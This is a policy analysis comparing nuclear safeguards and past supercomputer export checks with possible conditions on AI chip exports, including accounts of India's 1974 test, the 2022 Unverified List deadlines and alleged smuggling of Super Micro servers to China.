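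The treaty didn't settle whether a buyer that hadn't joined it had to open all its nuclear sites to inspection or only the ones that used the imports. Until 1992, most suppliers assumed that only the sites using the imports had to be open.

### How much, and how soon

IAEA safeguards have widened in three steps. Item-specific agreements cover only listed reactors, fuel or equipment, so a country can build an identical reactor nearby and keep inspectors out. The comprehensive agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, though for two decades inspectors mostly checked what the country had declared. The 1997 Additional Protocol, which each country accepts separately, gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

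In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries. Of these, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material.

To plan inspections, the IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It then estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The table combines figures from the agency's 2022 glossary with the detection goals in its 2001 edition.

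| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
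| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Some inspection goals are lenient. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could make it into bomb parts before the next one.

An inspector could use the same method for chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the Johor firm's H200s nearly ten months, so quarterly checks would be frequent enough to catch it. They would probably miss a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would take three days.

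The agency also decides how sure it needs to be, defining a "high" chance of detection as 90 percent and a "low" one as 20 percent. If 5 percent of the Johor chips were missing, an inspector would need to check 45 at random for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing, but only five for a 20 percent chance.

Inspectors can count reactor fuel assemblies, but they have to estimate the amount of plutonium in liquid flowing through pipes. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the operator could take enough for a bomb without the accounts showing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore adds cameras and seals. It also assumes that cheats will forge records, borrow material from another site during a visit, or replace fuel assemblies with dummies.

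### India's peaceful explosion

In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water. India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only" (Abraham and Ramana), and the American heavy water came with a similar condition. CIRUS had few safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

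The suppliers had years of warning that India interpreted the promise differently. According to the National Security Archive, Canadian officials learned in 1968 that India might be working on a nuclear device, and Indian officials insisted that "any peaceful purposes" could include explosives, for example to move earth. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider any nuclear explosion a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. But neither supplier could enforce its interpretation except by cutting off cooperation.

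On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The CIRUS reactor had made most of the plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), written that day, the American diplomat Schneider reported that India did not accept the American interpretation of the agreement. He found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements about their plans. Many countries nevertheless condemned the test as a violation of the peaceful-use agreements, according to NTI's *India Nuclear Overview*.

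Abraham and Ramana point out that a peaceful nuclear explosive is technically no different from a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never signed, therefore bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, whatever their intended use.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but couldn't take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran on natural uranium that India could produce itself and kept operating until 2010. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* describes American documents estimating that India could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year, or one and a half significant quantities. India also used a Canadian-built power reactor in Rajasthan as the model for later reactors that were closed to inspectors, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

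### Threats to withhold fuel

After the test, American officials worried that the treaty might be dead, but it gained several important members within two years. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to show that threats from suppliers were a large part of the reason.

Italy had signed but not ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it depended on imported uranium. It sought a waiver to keep receiving fuel without ratifying, but the other governments refused. Italy ratified in the spring of 1975, and Prime Minister Moro explained that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

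In January 1975 Canada told South Korea that it could buy the power reactor it wanted only if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and President Park decided within weeks to ratify. Several scholars had attributed his decision to a threat from the US Congress to hold up a loan for a different reactor, but O'Mahoney shows that Congress acted after Park had decided. Ratification didn't end South Korea's secret nuclear weapons programme, which stopped in December 1976 after making little technical progress and facing further American threats.

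Japan took longer to ratify the treaty because its suppliers sent mixed signals. In January 1972 President Nixon privately advised Prime Minister Sato not to hurry, to "keep any potential enemy concerned", meaning China. Japanese opponents of the treaty later used this as evidence that Washington didn't want Japan to join, and pointed out that the United States was offering reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Their argument weakened once the United States insisted that both countries open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and Japan ratified in June 1976. Buyers evidently watch what a supplier asks of its other customers, which is one reason the secrecy of licence terms for companies like G42 matters.

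### Tarapur

The United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to India's test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). The group began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules, which at first required inspection only of the supplied goods.

US Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, went further by requiring buyers without nuclear weapons to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the law aimed to make the United States a reliable supplier to countries with good non-proliferation policies. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 1981 that the law's effect had been limited because the government hadn't fully implemented it and few other countries had accepted its terms.

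The main test of the law was at Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai that the United States had built and agreed in 1963 to fuel. The IAEA already inspected Tarapur, but India refused to open its other sites. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, had to decide on two fuel shipments. The commission's general counsel wrote in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (Bickwit, 1980) that the main legal question was whether the full-scope rule applied to these shipments. The commission refused the licences, but President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by two votes. One reason for sending the fuel was a fear that India would treat a cut-off as a breach of contract and stop inspections of the American fuel it already had.

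In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France belonged to the suppliers group but broke none of its rules, because inspectors would continue to visit Tarapur. France did not impose the stricter American condition, so India kept its power station running and its other sites closed to inspectors. Sarkar (2018) describes State Department officials who had argued for selling reactors on the ground that another country would otherwise sell them and "possibly not enforce equally stringent safeguards".

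### Cheating under inspection

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and always accounted for the declared fuel there. But Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. They later learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to make a bomb before anyone could stop it.

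The discovery changed how safeguards worked. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) use 1991 as one of the dividing lines between stages in the history of IAEA safeguards. In 1992, the suppliers group made full-scope safeguards a condition of major exports and began controlling dual-use equipment, much of which Iraq had been able to buy openly. An IAEA programme started in 1993 led to the Additional Protocol in 1997.

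In North Korea, inspectors could show from physical evidence that a declaration was false. The country told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.35 years. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the amount present shows when the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

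2^(t/14.35) − 1

That gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all its plutonium would have been the same age, but the inspectors' samples came from at least three separations over about three years.

Catching North Korea in a lie did not stop its nuclear programme. The country refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended that decision after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, arguing that it did not need to give more notice because most of the required three months had already run in 1993 (*UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2011). The next month the IAEA's board reported to the Security Council that the agency could no longer verify what was happening to the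 country's nuclear material. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors can also lose access suddenly. IAEA (2025) reports that the agency stopped verification in Iran when Israel began attacking the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Even if accurate, that estimate became less useful with each month without inspections.

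### Parts from a machine shop in Malaysia

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought parts in Europe through agents and front companies, often choosing items that no export list covered. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

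In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. A precision engineering company near Kuala Lumpur had made the parts for a customer in Dubai. The Malaysian police concluded that the company had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

A simple check of the order against the customer's stated business would probably have found nothing wrong, just as it would have cleared the drug-research tenant in Johor. Article III's supply rule didn't help either. It covers nuclear material and specially designed equipment, but the manufacturer didn't know it was making such equipment.

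### An exception for India

In September 2008 the suppliers group exempted India from its full-scope rule at the request of the Bush administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The US-India nuclear agreement took effect that December. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards, including some that had been closed to inspectors, but kept the other eight and its weapons facilities outside safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan are still the only three countries with item-specific safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

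Supporters of the exemption argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that refusing to supply India had not made it give up its weapons. The refusal did leave India short of uranium, and by the mid-2000s many of its power reactors were running well below capacity. Critics argued that imported fuel for the inspected reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. McGuire makes the same argument about American chips freeing Chinese ones for the army.

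India rejected the suppliers' terms for 34 years and then got most of what it wanted because Washington had come to value it as a partner. That precedent may have done more damage than the fuel itself, because it gives any government that expects to become more useful to the United States a reason to hold out too.

### Did the conditions restrain anyone?

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. There are nine today. North Korea is the only country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons and later tested one. That record is encouraging, but supply conditions don't fully explain it, since many countries had alliances that protected them or didn't want the bomb.

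Scholars have tried to separate these causes, with mixed results. O'Mahoney cites research by Scott Sagan, and by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, as evidence that the treaty influenced many decisions to hold back from nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that, on average, joining the treaty either made no difference to whether a country received civilian nuclear technology or made it less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. This counts against the view that countries joined to get supplies. Fuhrmann has argued elsewhere that civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely, especially in countries facing military threats.

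O'Mahoney replies that successful threats are hard to see in the statistics. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified, so nobody cut off their supplies, and a researcher counting cut-offs would find none. Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, makes a related argument in "The secret success of nonproliferation sanctions". The visible cases are mostly failures because they involve the countries that weren't deterred.

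Threats to withhold supply seem to have worked best before delivery, on countries that needed regular imports and had friendly relations with the supplier. They worked poorly on India, which could fuel its CIRUS reactor itself. Inspections worked well at declared sites, where Iraq kept its accounts in order for years, but were bad at finding undeclared ones. The measurements in North Korea were a technical success, but the Security Council failed to act on them in time.

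### How far chips resemble plutonium

Several plans for governing AI borrow from this regime. Critics object that nuclear material is physical, while AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that the equipment used to train AI models is physical, even though the finished models are not. He also notes that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a register of them would affect almost no one else.

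Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, but a diverted chip leaves less evidence. Inspectors can use plutonium dust on a surface to disprove its owner's account years later, whereas a data centre that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other once someone has deleted the logs.

A limit is also harder to set for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The November rule's limit of about 760 H200s serves a similar purpose, but if training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a job that needs 760 H200s today would need about 28 in three years.

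Supply conditions are easier to enforce on chips in one respect, because fewer producers can make them. Khan could order centrifuge parts from an ordinary machine shop, but no such shop can make an H200. But France's role at Tarapur shows that one willing alternative supplier can defeat a condition, especially if the buyer needs only a modest amount.

Chips also go out of date quickly, whereas CIRUS was still useful 36 years after the test. In this respect, chips are more like the reactor fuel that Italy and Japan had to keep buying than the reactor that India already had. However, 8 kg of diverted plutonium is enough for about one bomb, while someone who diverts chips for long enough to train a model can copy the model as often as they like and no longer needs those chips.

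The comparison between nuclear materials and AI chips is weakest on whether the danger lies in the item or in its use. Inspectors don't need to know why somebody wants eight kilograms of undeclared separated plutonium to be alarmed by it, whereas most chips are harmless with most users. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that agreements to supply AI chips are about as verifiable as past agreements on nuclear energy, but that the risk of misuse after delivery will remain the main limit on them. Rules about what chips compute are largely unverifiable today, though Harack, Trager and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make them verifiable for data centres.

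The nuclear regime moved away from trying to judge use. The older item-specific agreements forbid using supplied material for "any military purpose". Comprehensive agreements under the treaty forbid nuclear explosives, and even let a country withdraw material from safeguards to power submarines. A chip condition modelled on this would drop the promise of no military use and instead limit something an inspector can count, such as how much computing one tenant may rent. It would also let some military work through.

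## What checks on exported computers and other dual-use goods achieved

Supercomputers are a closer precedent for AI chips than plutonium is, because the danger of both comes from what people calculate with them. The same machine can forecast the weather or model a nuclear explosion. The danger also depends on who owns it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, points out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. A fast computer does more for a country that has already tested nuclear weapons, because the country can use its test data to run simulations in place of further tests.

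From the 1980s, the United States sold its fastest computers to some countries only under a security safeguard plan. The buyer signed the plan, and sometimes its government had to certify it. A plan could limit who used the computer, require a log of the jobs it ran, and require the supplier to station staff on site.

### A Cray for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon rains. Some Americans feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union, which had close ties with India. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that negotiators took a year to reach a tentative agreement in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine.

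India wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for a lesser model in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament the next month that this model, the X-MP/14, had identical processors but less capacity (Rajya Sabha, 1987). Washington had therefore limited how much computing power India could buy, much as BIS now limits how much a data centre can rent to Chinese companies.

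*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) describes how the Cray went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994. The terms barred its use for space and nuclear research. Indian newspapers complained that guards had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations. If so, the restriction was working, because someone in the room could see who had come and ask why. But this took permanent staff for one computer, and few governments would accept foreign guards in thousands of data centres.

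India also decided to build its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. Washington's refusal to sell India some machines probably influenced this decision more than the terms of the Cray sale did. In 1991 Cray also abandoned a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore because of an American limit on computer speed, according to Business Standard.

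India still wanted American computers after the new centre opened. In 1998 its weather service was planning to replace its old Cray with another one for about 500 million rupees. Conditions and refusals had given India a reason to develop alternatives, but after ten years these had not replaced American ones for every user.

American officials disagreed about whether safeguards could work without strict limits on access. When Israel wanted a Cray supercomputer that university scientists would share, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy at first opposed the sale. The Department of Energy then changed its mind about the Cray but opposed selling Israel several smaller machines, because it thought a scientist working on a bomb would be harder to catch on a small computer in his own laboratory. The manufacturer also thought that the need for secrecy would deter weapons designers from putting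 their data on an open network. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes an official who opposed the sale as saying that safeguards were "impossible with such wide access". A cloud company with hundreds of tenants has the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Computers that went astray

In 1996 the Clinton administration dropped the licence requirement for many fast computers. For 50 countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia, a sale to a civilian buyer needed no licence if the computer ran at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), while a sale to a military buyer needed one above 2,000 MTOPS. Between those two speeds, the exporter had to decide whether the buyer was civilian or military.

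According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), American companies sent several such computers without the required licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China in 1997. One Sun Microsystems computer reached a military institute in Changsha, and China returned it after the US government objected, though suppliers rarely recover diverted goods.

Some licensed goods were also diverted. In 1994 the Commerce Department let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sell machine tools to a Chinese state company for use in making civilian airliners, but some ended up at a factory in Nanchang that made military aircraft. McDonnell Douglas discovered this and told the government. A seller with staff in the country may therefore notice a diversion before an inspector does, though a company hoping for more orders has a reason not to report it.

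### A visit after every shipment

In November 1997, Congress responded to the computer cases by enacting two main requirements as part of the defence act for 1998. An exporter had to tell the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in one of the 50 countries. Other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after shipment, whether or not it was exported under a licence.

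The notices worked fairly well. By March 1999 exporters had sent in 938, and agencies had objected to 101 of the proposed sales. Only 16 of those got licences. The department refused six and returned the rest unprocessed, which also blocked them. Nine of the buyers that drew objections had earlier received fast computers without a licence. Some exporters avoided the process by offering a machine just under 2,000 MTOPS, much as Nvidia later designed slower chips to fit under American limits.

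The visits went much less well, as GAO's count for the first year shows.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China refused inspection visits, citing sovereignty, until it and the United States reached a non-binding arrangement in June 1998. Even then, it would not let inspectors see the 105 computers that had already arrived. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required, which US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain. Congress had ordered US officials to carry out the visits, which needed China's permission, but the computers could be shipped without that permission.

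Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable. That count excluded a visit it had not yet closed, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

### What an inspector could learn

On a visit, officials checked the computer's serial number and location, whether anyone had upgraded it, and who could use it remotely. They also looked for security that seemed too strict for a commercial building. As Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told the Senate, such visits could detect and deter the physical diversion of a computer but did not verify how it was used.

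*Export Controls* (GAO, 2004) found similar limits in checks on dual-use goods of all kinds. It examined 428 checks that officials made in countries of concern between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, when Commerce approved 7,680 licences for those countries. Inspectors rated 82 percent of the checks favourable, but in 62 of those cases nobody had seen the item. In Russia, for instance, agents visited a company that had bought thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country, and the agents took the company's word for how it was using them.

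Commerce had attached conditions to 99 percent of the licences. GAO auditors visited or spoke to 25 companies that had received goods, and only five had a copy of the conditions. One Indian company gave the auditors its sales contract when they asked for the conditions. Nine of the 25 said inspectors had not asked about compliance. Most inspectors who answered a GAO survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks.

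Checks could work better when the condition was technical and the inspectors understood it. A licence for chip-making equipment might specify the size of the circuits the buyer could make with it. In February 2003 a team of Commerce and Defense Department engineers spent a day learning about such equipment, then inspected a company's equipment in China and concluded that the company was complying. The engineers could judge this from the machine and its settings, but they would have found it much harder to judge whether the finished circuits would go into civilian or military products.

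### When ordinary computers caught up

The Commerce Department warned GAO in 1999 that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer the law covered, because computers were getting faster and cheaper. It offered no analysis to support this, but it was right about the trend. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or three to six times the speed that had triggered a visit in 1998.

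The government kept the law but raised the threshold. Exporters had to report shipments of computers above 6,500 MTOPS from January 2000 and above 12,500 from August 2000. By 2004 the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original. Industry groups wanted Congress to repeal the rules, but the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003.

In 2006 President Bush replaced MTOPS with a new measure of computer performance and set a higher limit. Since the previous change, in 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that, under the new limit, all but one could go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions. It also found that the administration had not properly assessed what armies could do with these computers, as the law required. The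 Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too fast for a complete assessment.

The reporting duty was still in American regulations in July 2026, according to *High performance computers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. It covers only very fast machines, those above the current limit. BIS may also raise the threshold in the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. If it leaves the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP while chips improve, a growing number of ordinary data centres will need licences, but if it raises the threshold to keep up, Chinese tenants will get more computing.

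### End-use checks today

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau now stations export control officers at American embassies and consulates, and they did about 88 percent of the checks. Other embassy staff and special agents sent from the United States did the rest.

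An officer can rate a check favourable, unfavourable (for example because the goods have gone elsewhere) or unverified, often because the company couldn't be found or wouldn't cooperate. In *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, counted 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, mainly on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. About 80 percent were favourable, 6 percent unfavourable and 14 percent unverified. The State Department's separate checks on arms exports produce bad results more often, but in under a third of cases closed in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

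These figures don't show how common diversion is, since officials choose shipments that look risky. A senior official compared the search to finding a needle in a haystack. Officials also choose shipments inconsistently. In interviews with the auditors, one specialist reported searching shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the official guidance on priorities.

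The auditors also found that the files on 111 of 157 checks lacked supporting records, such as shipping papers or evidence from the visit. For seven of them, staff could not find the inspector's report. A supervisor who reads only a short summary can't easily tell whether the inspector did a careful inspection or only talked to a sales manager.

The inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks approved in China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, against more than nine million exports. Most of those exports were probably harmless goods that needed no licence, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall in checks. More worryingly, officials never carried out 23 of the approved checks, and management learned this only from the auditors.

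### Visits in China

After 1998 the Chinese government slowly allowed more checks, and the Commerce Department announced its hundredth in China around the end of 2000. But the government still limited the number of checks each year and insisted on its own procedures. Hong Kong, by contrast, let American officials check whatever they liked without telling the authorities.

In spring 2004, after years of negotiation, the United States and China agreed on new procedures for visits. American officials began more than 20 high-priority inspections, and by October they reported no resistance and no diversions. The agreement improved access, but Beijing still had to help arrange each visit and could delay one without openly refusing it. In December 2023, a House committee concluded that meaningful checks in China were not possible and called for a new agreement or tighter export limits, according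 to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*.

For most of this period, delay had few visible consequences. A failed check put a company on an internal Watch List, which made BIS look harder at its later licence applications. GAO found in 2004 that such companies could still get licences, and that neither they nor their suppliers would know they were on the list, so the companies could hardly respond to the penalty.

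### The sixty-day deadlines

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced consequences for companies whose governments delayed checks. If a foreign government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters can still sell to a company on the Unverified List, with extra paperwork and without the usual licence exceptions. Sales to a company on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

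The same day, BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List and removed nine whose credentials it had confirmed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Their deadline was therefore 6 December.

On 16 December 2022, BIS took 26 more Chinese companies and one in Pakistan off the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List*, 2022). Its press release gives a net figure of 25 Chinese companies leaving all its restricted lists. In August 2023 it removed another 27 Chinese companies and six in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023). BIS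 said that its requests for checks in China had previously met long delays, and that the policy led directly to checks being scheduled.

The inspector general's figures fit that account. The American fiscal year 2023 began on 1 October 2022, six days before the new policy.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks approved for China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
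| 2024 | 174 |

These are checks that BIS approved, so some of the increase may reflect BIS asking more often, and checks in Hong Kong had always been easier. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions, which had made visits difficult, may also have contributed, but China didn't reopen its borders until January 2023, after the first 26 companies had come off the list. The deadline better explains those removals, although diplomacy may have helped with the August group. BIS announced that group's removal days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to China, where she discussed end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

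The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same policy to Russia, but Moscow kept preventing checks, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). The United States had already cut off most sensitive exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little left to protect by cooperating, whereas Chinese companies still had a lot of American trade to lose.

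Some members of Congress thought BIS had not been strict enough with China. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that two House Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, accused BIS of granting exemptions from the second deadline. If companies learned that BIS would waive the deadline, they would have much less reason to meet it.

### Why Beijing could say yes

The 2022 policy called for Beijing to let an American officer visit a company by a certain date. Both sides could see whether the visit had happened, which left no room to argue about compliance, as India and Canada had argued about what "peaceful" meant. Complying was also easy for Beijing, which had already accepted the principle of visits and did not have to open a military base or change its laws. India had to accept years of foreign security for its Cray supercomputer, which was far harder for a country that wanted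 to be seen as an equal.

The companies could also regain their standing by being removed from the list. BIS published the removals by name, which gave other listed companies a reason to press their own government for a visit.

The reward for cooperating with checks was less certain than it looked. In December 2022 BIS moved two Chinese companies, the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and Shanghai Micro Electronics, from the Unverified List to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to blocked visits. The US government was entitled to do that, but when a supplier keeps adding other reasons to cut buyers off, the promise of restored supply gives them less reason to cooperate.

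A term like this would require the Johor firm to show an inspector any 59 chips on the list within, say, two weeks of a request, or lose its next shipment until it did. The firm could comply cheaply if its chips were there. But it can't be sure of keeping a promise that no tenant will ever help a foreign army, and nobody could say what it must do to make up for a breach.

The policy secured visits, so its results were limited to what a visit could establish. When BIS cleared a company, it had confirmed that the company was real and could account for the goods it had received.

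## How controlled AI chips have been diverted

AI chip smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China, and may have disappeared by the time anyone asks questions. He said consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The paperwork for the first sale can be genuine except for the stated end user.

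Four US residents are charged with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Three other people allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators stopped two more alleged attempts, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 separate H200s.

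Chips become harder to trace with each extra country they pass through. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators didn't know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and they had to ask the Malaysian and American governments for information (Fortune, 2025). Malaysian customs officers sometimes catch chips in transit, as in October 2026, when they seized 30 servers worth $12 million (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*).

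### Replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro over sales to a Southeast Asian firm that they identify only as "Company-1". Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. They did not charge Super Micro, which says the men deceived it. The account below describes what the prosecutors allege.

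Sending servers with H100, H200 or B200 chips to China required a licence, which neither Super Micro nor the three men had. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who place Company-1 in Bangkok. Thailand was not yet among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, so the legality of the sales depended on whether Company-1 was the real user.

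Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives to order servers as if they were for Company-1 itself, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro shipped the servers through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not say exactly how much of that reached China, but they said at least $510 million worth did during a few weeks in April and May 2025.

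Super Micro's own compliance team made the first checks, holding up shipments and starting audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones.

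Before the Commerce Department's own inspection, planned for December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list, as officials did with exported computers in the 1990s, could have found nothing wrong.

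When it announced the charges, the Justice Department didn't say what first led investigators to the scheme. Its evidence includes encrypted messages and surveillance footage of Sun and the broker preparing the replicas.

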